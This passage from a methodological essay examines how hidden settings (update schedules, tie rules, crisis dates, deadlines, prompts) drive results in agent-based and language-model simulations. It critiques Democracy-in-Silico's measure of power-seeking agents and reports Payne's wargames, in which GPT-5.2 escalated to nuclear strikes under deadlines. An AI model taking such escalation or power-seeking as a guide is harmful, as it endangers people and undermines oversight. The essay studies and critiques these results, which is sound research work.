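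If only one defector converts, the defectors on either side each touch four cooperators and score 7.6. The highest-scoring cooperator in the convert's neighborhood scores 7, so the convert goes back to defecting at its next turn. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, which is more than any cooperator can score, so defectors advance from corners under both schedules. Cooperators regain ground along the sides only under synchronous updating.

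Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results survived in continuous time, with players at random positions, and when chance partly determined who won a site. The two findings are compatible, because Huberman and Glance had tested only one value of b, and cooperation can survive asynchronous updating at other values.

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) later ran 1,681 different two-player games on grids of 10,000 players, a hundred times each, with several rules for copying neighbours and with both schedules. They found that an effect of the schedule was "the exception rather than the rule". Under the copy-the-best rule, the effect was large only in a small region of games that includes Huberman and Glance's example.

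That supports the 1994 reply on the schedule, but not its broader claim. When players copied a more successful neighbour only with some probability, the grid hardly helped cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas. The critics had found a real artefact, but the copying rule affected the results more than the schedule did.

In other games, the updating schedule can reverse an effect. EvoLudo, an online laboratory for such models, includes the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In one version, players in a well-mixed population cooperate about 30 per cent of the time. On a grid with synchronous updating, they cooperate about 10 per cent of the time, so spatial structure appears to inhibit cooperation. With asynchronous updating, it promotes cooperation.

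Testing only fully synchronous and fully asynchronous updating may not be enough either. The survey *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes work by Grilo and Correia, who varied the degree of synchrony gradually and found that cooperation could change abruptly. Asynchronous updating is also not always more realistic. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) mentions traffic models, which behave more like real traffic when all the cars move at once.

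### Turn order in language-model simulations

When language models take turns speaking, the order changes the text that later speakers receive. *When Order Matters* (2026) distinguishes this from shuffling a fixed set of statements, because changing the first speaker also changes what later speakers say.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Order had a statistically significant effect on attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had spoken first. A researcher would therefore find a much larger order effect by measuring attitudes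 after the first round than by measuring them at the end.

Many simulations also need a rule for when each agent can act. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that language-model agents on a simulated email network answer far too readily, so this rule largely determines the traffic. A statistical schedule fitted to earlier messages matched real email best, and did better than letting the agents decide when to check their mail next. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) also fits its schedule to data, using 6.6 million recorded events. In both cases, the designer sets the timing from data that others can check.

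### Democracy-in-Silico: two crises in ten ticks

A fixed calendar is harder to defend when a study draws broad conclusions about institutions. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) asked whether constitutions and mediated debate can restrain power-seeking among artificial agents. Their society has 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. A run lasts ten ticks, each standing for a legislative session. At tick 4, a budget crisis opens a 40 per cent shortfall. At tick 9, a severe water shortage coincides with rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

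The agents' personas include childhood traumas, deepest fears and "triggers", words or situations such as "emergency powers" or "betrayal" that can make an agent lose its composure. Srinivasan and Patapati wrote the crises to set off these triggers, and the second is called "Scarcity Betrayal".

They varied three institutions. Elections were either first-past-the-post or proportional, and debate was either free or led by the mediator. The charter was either minimal or a "Constitutional AI" charter, which puts principles such as including minorities, making trade-offs explicit and putting public welfare first into the prompts of the legislators and the executive.

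The main outcome measure is the Power-Preservation Index. Coded rules scan speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or anti-democratic language in eight categories, including suppression of the opposition and emergency overreach, and weight each instance by severity. The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate, 0.92 with the fuller charter and free debate, and 0.45 with the fuller charter and the mediator. Across the same three conditions, the number of policies enacted rose from 2 to 6 to 9.

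Three two-way choices make eight configurations, but the paper tabulates only these three. All three use first-past-the-post elections, so the results provide no evidence about proportional representation. None combines a mediator with a minimal charter, so a reader can't tell whether the mediator alone would have achieved as much.

The timing of the crises also affects the result, because the budget crisis has six ticks after it and the water crisis has one. If harm faded at the rates in the table at the start of this section, the harm from the budget crisis would fall by 64 per cent by the end of the run and the harm from the water crisis by 16 per cent, and a reading taken then would attribute both reductions to governance. An index compiled over the whole run has a related weakness, because it mixes calm and turbulent ticks in proportions that the designers set. If the institutions matter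 mainly during a crisis, moving the crises earlier will enlarge the difference between the institutions, and moving them later will shrink it.

Srinivasan and Patapati don't report the index at each tick or any results for a society without crises, so we can't tell how much of the difference the crises produced. Their most vivid example of misconduct, a legislator who threatens to gut her colleagues' local projects, does come from a debate on the budget crisis. The standard deviations they report are small (0.21, 0.14 and 0.09), but these measure variation across what they call "a small number" of seeds, all with the crises on the same dates.

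The index also overlaps with the instructions. Under the fuller charter, legislators are told to include the minority, and the index counts proposals to ban the minority party from a debate. It also counts talk of emergencies, which the crises make more likely. The language models could have ignored the charter, so this result was not a matter of arithmetic, unlike the integrity scores in the studies by de Curtò and colleagues. But it is mostly evidence that agents given instructions about public welfare use fewer phrases that conflict with those instructions, in a session with two provocations at chosen moments. To support its conclusion that constitutionalism and mediation are "remarkably effective at aligning societies of complex AI agents", the paper would need runs with the provocations at other dates, the missing configurations, and a measure of what the agents did with power as well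 as how they talked about it.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A designer can also tell the agents when the run will end, and they then factor that into their reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides choose simultaneously from 30 actions, which the program values from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war). The players see descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Nine games were open-ended, with a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

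| | Mean action, open-ended | Mean action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

On average, only GPT-5.2 escalated much more under a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning on the escalation scale. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Claude behaved much as before but began to lose. GPT-5.2 also met Gemini more often in the deadline games, but that can't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.2 went from three defeats to three victories against Claude alone.

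More seriously, Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline, and he acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The open-ended games concern wavering allies and rising or declining powers. In one deadline scenario, Payne tells the leaders that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and in another he tells them to consider all options because the alternative is national annihilation. GPT-5.2 peaked between 725 and 1,000 in those two. In a contest over mineral rights, which had a deadline but no such encouragement, it peaked between 450 and 725. That is still higher than its usual range in open-ended games (125 to 450), so the deadline probably had some effect of its own, but the games don't show how much.

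Payne mentions in passing that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, before the program enforced the deadline. Comparing those rounds with the later ones would help most, but he gives no figures for them, and his list of the nine open-ended games does not include that scenario.

The rules also reward late escalation. Territory moves towards the side that escalates further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points ends the game. Otherwise, whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins. A side that is behind on the last turn can therefore win only by escalating further than its opponent, and damage to its forces no longer matters because no turns remain. Threats of strategic attack count for much less until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gives both sides a reason to use one.

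Accidents also push towards escalation. Actions at the nuclear level have a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three rungs, and they never move down. Both times GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war, it had chosen a lower action (950 in one game and 725 in the other), and the accident rule raised it to that level.

GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike on the last turn of the minerals game by writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", which was correct under the rules. But the rules did not dictate its conduct, because the other two models played under the same rules and their average level of escalation hardly changed. Payne's games are good evidence that restraint in one setting is a poor guide to restraint in another. They are weaker evidence that deadlines make language models aggressive in general, because a real government does not win a crisis by being ahead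 at a fixed deadline.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike on turn 19 of 20. If the game had ended after turn 18, GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious.

### What the agents know about the end

When a simulation ends and when its agents expect it to end are separate settings. In game theory, the expected end affects which strategies are rational. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know, cooperating can be rational.

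*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake of this kind. Its first version described a game that ended at a random point between rounds 7 and 15, with the upper limit known to the players. The program actually ran 15 rounds every time and gave the players no information about the ending. They cooperated in roughly 90 per cent of their moves right through the last round. The first version judged this cooperation against the theory for a known ending, which predicts constant defection. The corrected version withdraws that prediction as inapplicable, although the moves are unchanged.

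*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) deliberately withholds the game's length from the agents. Its code stops after ten periods, but the prompt describes the number of periods as unknown.

Experiments that test the ending directly suggest that its effect varies between models, as it did in Payne's games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) varied the stated horizon as a separate treatment. A 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens to cooperation when the game had only a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed end. Smaller models did not react. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and they earn most together if both keep it at 3.75. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the final round, exactly the quantity that maximised its own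 profit.

### Random dates and whole trajectories

The simplest remedy is to draw the dates at random. *Democracy-in-Silico* places a budget crisis and a later water crisis within ten ticks, which allows 45 pairs of dates. It could have drawn a new pair for every seed without adding any runs. Both arms of a comparison should use the same dates, just as they should use the same seeds. Results should also be reported by date, because an average over all dates may hide the fact that a safeguard works only against early shocks.

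Run length can be random too. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ended repeated games with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent after each round, which gives average lengths of 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. The agents knew the odds, so the researchers could also test how agents behave when they expect a game to end soon.

Randomising does not help if all the runs are too short. Roca and colleagues criticised an earlier study by Christoph Hauert for stopping after 48 steps on a grid of 51 × 51 players, because they found that grids of this size needed well over a thousand steps to settle. Hauert had kept the runs short to avoid effects from the edges of the grid, but Roca and colleagues replied that the way to avoid them is to use a larger grid. A researcher comparing schedules also has to count time in updates per agent, since one synchronous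 step on Roca and colleagues' grids is equivalent to 10,000 single updates.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reran a collaborative task for language models with 10 and with 30 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about five times as many tasks as OpenAI's o3 in the short version (76.6 against 15.2) and about three times as many in the long one (261.6 against 80.0). Gemini led in both versions, but the size of its lead depended on when the task stopped.

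If a shock arrives early in a run, before the simulated society has settled, its effects get mixed up with the changes caused by settling. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) gives its agents random first login times and lets their activity stabilise before any treatment begins.

Reporting the whole trajectory removes much of the temptation to pick a favourable k and allows measures that depend less on the final date. One such measure is total harm, summed over all steps from the shock onwards. In the model at the start of this section, it is 2,000 in the ungoverned arm and 500 in the governed one, a reduction of 75 per cent. The run must still be long, because the reduction in the running total is only 8 per cent one step after the shock and 62 per cent after twenty steps.

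A reporting standard can make these choices visible. *ODD+LLM* (2026) asks authors to state how long a step lasts, who acts when, and whether agents act simultaneously, in sequence or asynchronously. Other people can then test the schedule, even if the authors have not.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows much of this advice. It simulates 100 agents for 336 hours, and in the shock condition the number of tourists rises fourteenfold between hours 84 and 143. The paper uses the same nine seeds for the runs with and without the surge, plots the surge hour by hour, and leaves eight simulated days afterwards for the town to recover. Five further runs without a shock last 2,016 hours or more and show how the town drifts when undisturbed. The surge always comes on the fourth day, so the runs can't show whether a town that had run for longer before the surge would have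 coped differently.

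## Which classical findings depended on a hidden setting?

Huberman and Glance noticed within a year that cooperation on Nowak and May's grid could depend on simultaneous updating. Other well-known simulation results depended on settings that went unexamined for longer. Three of the models below come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, alone or with collaborators. His models were influential and short enough to describe in a few pages, so other people could rebuild them and find out what made them work. The number of his models here is not a sign that he was unusually careless.

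### Agents that could not refuse their doubles

When unrelated individuals help each other, the usual explanation is reciprocity: A helps B because B, or somebody who hears about it, may help A later. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, argued that similarity can be enough. Each of their 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for some arbitrary visible trait such as an accent, and a tolerance. When agent A gets a chance to help agent B, it does so if

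|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A.

If A helps B, A loses 0.1 and B gains 1. Each agent has three chances to help per generation, with partners drawn at random. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random and gives an offspring to the higher scorer. The offspring inherits the winner's tag and tolerance, except that one in ten receives a new random tag and one in ten has its tolerance shifted up or down, typically by about 0.01. If the shift takes the tolerance below 0, the program resets it to 0.

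Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, the agents took 73.6 per cent of their chances to help, without any memory of past encounters. In a typical run, a cluster of agents with nearly the same tag soon makes up 75 to 80 per cent of the population. Ten generations after a cluster becomes dominant, 97 per cent of its members have exactly the same tag.

An agent helped another if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Because tolerance could not be lower than 0, agents always had to help others with identical tags. A mutant could only stop helping agents whose tags differed at least slightly from its own.

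Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, reran the model with one change, letting tolerance fall to −0.000001, at which an agent helps nobody. The rate of helping dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent. Once agents can refuse to help agents identical to themselves, a mutant that takes help and gives none does better than its neighbours and spreads. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that cooperation based on similarity was "a rule that was built into the model".

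Riolo and colleagues, in a reply printed alongside, confirmed the rerun but rejected the conclusion. They objected that the new version produced too high a rate of agents who never help. The objection is fair, because when a parent's tolerance is barely above zero, half of all shifts take its offspring below zero, so about one offspring in twenty refuses everyone. They found that cooperation could still emerge with a weaker bias, or with a separate inherited switch for never helping, though how much depended on many factors. The reply contains no figures for these versions.

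They also argued that cooperation can't have been built in, because it nearly vanishes at some settings. When agents had one chance to help per generation instead of three, they helped only 2.1 per cent of the time. They were right by the definition of a built-in result, since the model could produce a different outcome and did. But the rule fixed what happened between identical agents, and it was not yet known how much of the helping took place between them.

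Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, answered that question after writing the model twice, independently, from the published description. Helping between agents with different tags was almost nil. They also ran several variants, with these rates of helping:

| Version | Two chances per generation | Three chances |
|---|---|---|
| Original publication | 4.3% | 73.6% |
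| Rebuilt, ties settled at random | 42.6% | 73.7% |
| Rebuilt, ties won by the agent whose turn it is | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Help only if the difference is strictly less than the tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tolerances fixed at 0, ties settled at random | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| All tolerances fixed at 0, ties won by the agent whose turn it is | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slight noise in inherited tags, ties settled at random | 3.1% | 4.0% |

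Replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than" has the same effect as Roberts and Sherratt's change, because an agent with zero tolerance can then refuse to help another with an identical tag. It eliminated helping at every cost and every number of chances to help in the original tables. Adding a little noise to inherited tags makes exact copies rare without changing the rule, and it reduced helping to 4 per cent. This suggests that agents had been helping exact copies, because helping should have fallen much less if they had been helping others who were merely similar.

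Fixing every tolerance at 0 switches off the mechanism that the original paper was about. Yet if ties in score are settled at random, agents help slightly more than they did before tolerances were fixed. The tie rule matters because all the tags differ at the start, so with zero tolerance nobody helps and all scores are equal. If the agent whose turn it is wins every tie, each agent leaves exactly one offspring, and duplicates hardly ever arise. If ties are settled at random, some agents leave two offspring, and those duplicates begin to help each other. Under the tie rule that matches the original results, tolerance does matter, because it gets the first clusters started.

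Edmonds and Hales therefore restated the finding to say that compulsory gifts between agents with identical tags can sustain cooperation, as long as the agents can copy themselves exactly. This is close to the idea of helping one's kin. Axelrod and other collaborators later obtained cooperation from tags with cheaters present, but their agents interacted only with neighbors.

### Norms that lasted a hundred generations

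In 1986 Axelrod used a simulation to study how a society without a police force keeps its norms. Twenty agents repeatedly get the chance to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 point from everyone else. Each chance has a randomly drawn probability of being seen, and an agent defects if its boldness is greater than that probability. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punisher then loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, high scorers leave two offspring, low scorers leave none and the rest leave one, with occasional mutations.

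Punishing lowers an agent's own score, so agents do better by leaving it to others, and the norm against defection tends to collapse. To prevent this, Axelrod added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. In all five of his 100-generation runs with the metanorm, boldness fell and vengefulness rose. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

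Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. Because mutation can turn any population into any other, the long-run share of time the model spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. The favourable starting conditions in Axelrod's conclusion therefore affect only the early part of a run.

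Galan and Izquierdo used a simplified mathematical version of the model, which has two stable states, to find out why the collapse takes so long. In one state, everybody defects and nobody punishes. In the other, vengefulness is at its maximum and boldness is 4/169, so agents defect only when the chance of being seen is below about 2.4 per cent. Defections are then so rare and well hidden that an agent who fails to punish one is very unlikely to be caught, which gives forgiving agents a small advantage. Vengefulness drifts downwards until a bold mutant can defect with impunity.

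The norm's survival also depended on the size of the punishments and of the gain from defecting. A defector gains at most 3 in a round but can lose 171 if all 19 other agents punish the defection. An agent who never punishes can be punished for that up to 342 times, losing 3,078. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic for people to care less about a failure to punish than about the offence. When they divided the punisher's and the target's losses from this second kind of punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. More temptation makes agents a little bolder, so defections continue to be seen and punished.

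Three other ways of choosing parents also favour high scorers, as Axelrod's does, but their results varied greatly. When the program picks two agents at random and copies the better one, the norm soon collapses in almost every run.

Galan and Izquierdo's rerun also had a hidden setting. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, report that the norm collapsed in nearly 70 per cent of its runs, and they trace much of this to what happens when nobody defects. All scores are then 0, so every agent counts as a high scorer and leaves two offspring, and the program deletes half the offspring at random to keep the population at 20. This deletion can change average vengefulness a lot in one step. In their example, the average falls from 0.71 to 0.55 although no agent has done better than any other.

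In their own version, agents with equal scores leave one offspring each, and only 128 of 1,000 runs ended in collapse. Axelrod's paper doesn't specify how to keep the population constant, so neither version contradicts it. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a note that the handling of equal scores could significantly change the long-term results.

Galan and Izquierdo reported that a lower mutation rate brings collapse sooner. But in runs of a million generations, Mahmoud and colleagues found that collapse was most common, at about 80 per cent, when the rate was near 0.005, half of Axelrod's value, and that it never occurred at 0.0001.

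Axelrod's original claim holds in part. Metanorms can quickly establish a norm from random beginnings and keep it for a long time. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod. Whether the norm lasts permanently depends on the payoffs, the mutation rate and how the model implements reproduction. It isn't obvious which time horizon is relevant, because the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts in a real society.

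### Cultural borders that a single change can reopen

Axelrod (1997) models cultural influence among agents on a grid. Each agent has a list of features, such as language or religion, each with one of several possible traits. At each step, the program picks two neighbours. The probability that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, one copies a trait from the other. Every interaction makes two neighbours more alike, yet the grid often settles into several regions with different cultures. Axelrod took this to illustrate how local convergence can generate global polarization.

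The regions last because neighbours with no traits in common never interact. The run ends once every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, because nothing can change after that.

*Global culture* (Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2003) added one rule to Axelrod's model. With a small probability r at each step, a random agent's trait on a random feature changes to a random value. Axelrod had suggested this extension himself and called it cultural drift. In the original model, a grid of 2,500 agents with ten features goes from a single dominant culture to many cultures when the number of possible traits per feature passes about 50. Drift removes this transition. If r is small enough, one culture takes over nearly the whole grid, almost regardless of the number of traits.

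A random change can give two neighbours on opposite sides of a border their first trait in common. They can then interact, with a probability of one in ten if there are ten features, and each interaction makes the next more likely. Klemm and colleagues let a frozen grid settle again after each random change and repeated the cycle many times. The largest region sometimes shrank, but it usually grew until it covered the grid.

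More frequent changes produce diversity again, because new differences arise before the old ones have died out. Klemm and colleagues estimated the average time that a disturbance takes to disappear as

T = N ln N

steps, where N is the number of agents, and they found that the switch from one culture to many occurs when r is roughly 1/T. For 2,500 agents, T is about 20,000 steps, or about eight steps per agent. The critical rate is therefore on the order of one random change in the entire population in that time, which seems low for any real society.

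Axelrod's original model is the case r = 0, and its behaviour there can't be used to predict its behaviour at very small positive values of r. This kind of dependence is easy to miss because Axelrod's program left out the process that r controls, so there was no number in the program to vary.

T grows with the population, so in a very large population any fixed rate of change is enough to maintain diversity. Axelrod's conclusion survives to that extent, but the cultures in such a population keep changing, whereas his were frozen. Their diversity also no longer depends on the central premise of his theory, that people learn mainly from those who resemble them. When Klemm and colleagues let agents copy their neighbours regardless of similarity, the size of the largest region still varied with r and N in the same way.

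The form of the disturbance also matters. If it replaces all of an agent's traits at once, many cultures can survive when there are enough possible traits. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), by Andreas Flache and Michael Macy, found that diversity is much more robust when neighbours influence an agent jointly rather than one at a time. A group can then pull a deviant member back before the border between cultures dissolves. This supports Axelrod's conclusion, but through a different theory of influence.

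### When fewer connections help scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman reported in 2007 that a community of scientists can be more likely to reach the truth if its members share less information. In his model, which builds on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, scientists choose between an established treatment, whose effectiveness they know, and a new one. Those who think the new treatment is better test it, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The others use the established treatment and produce no new evidence about the new one.

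If the new treatment is better, the community fails when everyone gives up on it, because nobody then produces evidence that could change their minds. In a fully connected network, a run of unlucky results reaches all the scientists at once. In a ring, each scientist hears from only two others, so somebody is more likely to miss those results and keep testing. The ring takes longer to reach agreement but gets the answer right more often.

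How often bad luck occurs depends on the new treatment's advantage and the number of patients in each test. Suppose that the established treatment works half the time and the new one 50.1 per cent of the time, and that each scientist tests the new one on 1,000 patients a round. These values are close to those in Zollman's examples. The standard deviation of the success rate in a batch is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is sixteen times the new treatment's advantage. About 46 per cent of batches contain more failures than successes. If the new treatment worked 55 per cent of the time, fewer than one batch in a thousand would mislead in this way, and a sparse network would have very little misleading evidence to keep from spreading.

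In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the size of the community, the number of trials and the difference between the treatments. Sparse networks had an advantage only in a small part of the range, where learning is hard because the community is small, there are few trials or the treatments are nearly equal. Elsewhere, sparse and well-connected networks were about equally reliable, and the well-connected ones were faster.

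Unlike helping among the tagged agents, the Zollman effect isn't forced by a rule, and its explanation holds up within the model. But it occurs under a narrower range of conditions than it first seemed to. Much of science may well take place in the hard region, since easy questions don't stay open for long. Still, anyone who wants to advise a research field to communicate less would first have to show that the field is in that region, and the simulation can't do that. Zollman himself had shown in 2010 that the advice reverses when scientists are stubborn. If they begin with extreme opinions, they keep testing different treatments anyway, and limiting their communication does harm.

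### Schelling's result and the shape of preferences

The segregation in Schelling's model also seems to depend on a special setting, the sharp threshold at which each household moves. A household that requires 30 per cent of its neighbours to be of its own kind is equally content with 31 and 100 per cent, but leaves at 29. Real people probably respond more gradually.

In 2006, the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare tested whether segregation depended on households having a threshold. They compared households with thresholds to households with continuous preferences, for whom every small increase in their own group's share makes a neighbourhood somewhat more attractive. Only the populations with thresholds became highly segregated. This seemed plausible, because a small change in a neighbourhood can push many households past a threshold at once, whereas gradual responses create no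 such tipping point. If Bruch and Mare were right, the best-known result in agent-based modelling was largely an artefact of the threshold.

In a 2009 comment, Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy traced the contrast to an error in the simulation's code. After they corrected it, continuous preferences could also produce high segregation, as long as people's choices were not too random.

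A small example shows why chance matters so much here. In these models, the probability that a household chooses a given neighbourhood is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the neighbourhood's attractiveness and β determines how strongly attractiveness outweighs chance. Suppose a household chooses between two neighbourhoods, and its own group makes up 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second. With a threshold at 50 per cent, U is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With continuous preferences, U is the group's share, 0.6 or 0.4.

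If β is 1, the household picks the 60 per cent neighbourhood 73 per cent of the time with the threshold, but only 55 per cent of the time with continuous preferences. If β is 10, it does so nearly 100 per cent of the time with the threshold and 88 per cent with continuous preferences. If the choice is instead between neighbourhoods at 60 and 100 per cent, the threshold household is indifferent, while the household with continuous preferences and a β of 10 picks the more segregated one 98 per cent of the time. So a comparison at a single low β makes continuous preferences look harmless, although they keep driving segregation well past the point where a threshold would stop.

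Bruch and Mare accepted the correction in their reply. They maintained that the shape of preferences, together with the amount of chance, still affects how much segregation results. That narrower claim held up, but the claim that high segregation requires thresholds did not. This is the only case in this section that involved an error in the strict sense, since the other programs did what their designers intended.

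Schelling's result has also withstood changes to other secondary assumptions. Flache and Rainer Hegselmann replaced the square grid with irregular cells in 2001, and segregation still emerged. In 2007 the economists Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend gave every household a strict preference for an evenly mixed neighbourhood, and the board still segregated. The level of segregation varies with such details, and it fades with enough randomness. But the basic finding, that strong segregation can arise without equally strong dislike, does not depend on any one of these assumptions.

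### What the original checks held fixed

Riolo and colleagues tested their model more thoroughly than many modellers do. They tried seven values for the number of chances to help and seven for the cost of helping, started the agents with high and low tolerances, and replaced the rule for copying successful agents with a gentler one. But all of those tests used the same comparison of tags and the same minimum tolerance, so an agent could never refuse to help another agent with an identical tag. Trying more values for the other settings would not have changed this.

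More runs of Axelrod's metanorms model would not have helped either. His five runs of 100 generations all gave the same result, and so would nearly all of another thousand runs of that length. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the norm typically takes around 300,000 generations to collapse at his mutation rate. In the culture model, Axelrod varied the number of features and traits, but the frozen borders existed at only one value of a parameter that his program did not include. Zollman's case was simpler because the decisive numbers were already parameters, and someone only had to vary them widely enough.

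Edmonds and Hales found an ambiguity in the description of the tag model only by rebuilding it. At three chances per generation, both of their programs came within 0.3 percentage points of the published rate. If they had compared only that headline figure, they would have declared success. But at two chances there was a gap between 4.3 and 42.6 per cent, so they went back to the description and found that it gave no rule for ties. Because their two programs agreed with each other, they could rule out a slip in one of them.

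Some of the original researchers could not have run the decisive test. Galan and Izquierdo's main experiment covers a billion generations, two million times as many as Axelrod's five runs, and they point out that such computing power was not available in 1986. Axelrod also could not have run the decisive test of his most famous result, which came from tournaments around 1980 in which people submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The hidden setting was the field of opponents. *A new preprint* (2025) reports that the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th in a rerun with every strategy in a library of more than 250. Nearly all of the fifteen strategies above it had been trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

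## How do prompts script the behaviour of language-model agents?

In the tag model of Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, one comparison in the code forced agents to help others with identical tags. In a language-model simulation, a sentence in the prompt can dictate behaviour in the same way. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from a 2024 simulation of fake news, where the prompt told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should "demonstrate a similar tendency". If those agents then favour stories that suit them, they are following instructions, so the simulation is not evidence that the bias arises by itself.

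Prompts can also shape a result without giving any such order. A language model may recognise a well-known experiment from its training data and reproduce the published result. In many simulations, a second language model narrates what happens after each action, so the plot may come from that model rather than from the agents.

### From modelling to staging

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, show how a modeller can end up writing a script without meaning to. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, a classic account of how a new product spreads, with language-model agents. In the usual agent-based version, a consumer who has not yet bought the product makes two random draws each year and buys if either succeeds. One draw succeeds with probability p, which represents advertising. The other represents word of mouth and succeeds with probability

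q × (neighbours who have bought) / (all neighbours).

Anyone can change p or q and see how the sales curve bends.

The new version has 100 consumers with written personalities. Novy loves technology and wants to try everything first, while Stony is a cautious traditionalist. Each step of the model is a year, so one conversation between two agents has to represent a year of contact. Without instructions the agents may talk about the weather, so the modeller tells them to discuss the product and decide within ten rounds. Some conversations might never end, so the modeller adds a program or another agent to stop them. The agents forget earlier years, so the modeller builds a memory and tells them to consult it. Each of these choices is reasonable, but Zeng and colleagues argue that together they turn "modelling decisions" into "staging decisions" and the modeller into something like a script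 writer.

The choice of agent types alone determines much of the outcome. Zeng and colleagues use Everett Rogers's five types of consumer, from innovators to laggards, which he defined by how early people adopt. If the agents behave according to type, Novy will buy before Stony, and the adoption curve will largely reflect how many agents of each type the modeller created.

### The PIMMUR audit

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence of how common this is. They surveyed 42 simulations of collective human behaviour published between 2023 and 2025, and judged them by six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table uses their published coding to count failures among the 34 studies they could evaluate.

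| Principle | What it requires | Studies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in traits such as personality or nationality, and not only in name | 12 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not to statistics the researcher supplies | 14 |
| Memory | Agents carry what they have learned into later decisions | 16 |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected behaviour | 16 |
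| Unawareness | The models cannot tell which experiment they are in | 17 |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people, and not on another model | 20 |

Two authors coded each study independently, marking every principle as satisfied or violated. They settled disagreements by rechecking the text, the supplements and any available code. They excluded eight of the 42 studies because the frameworks were inaccessible. Of the remaining 34, only three satisfied all six principles: a simulator of trending topics, the social-media simulator OASIS, and the 2023 town of "generative agents" by Joon Sung Park and colleagues.

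The paper reports that 90.7 per cent of studies violate at least one principle. But 31 failures out of 34 is 91.2 per cent, and if all 42 studies are counted, with three passing, 39 failures is 92.9 per cent. The reported figure matches 39 out of 43, so it may be left over from an earlier count. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

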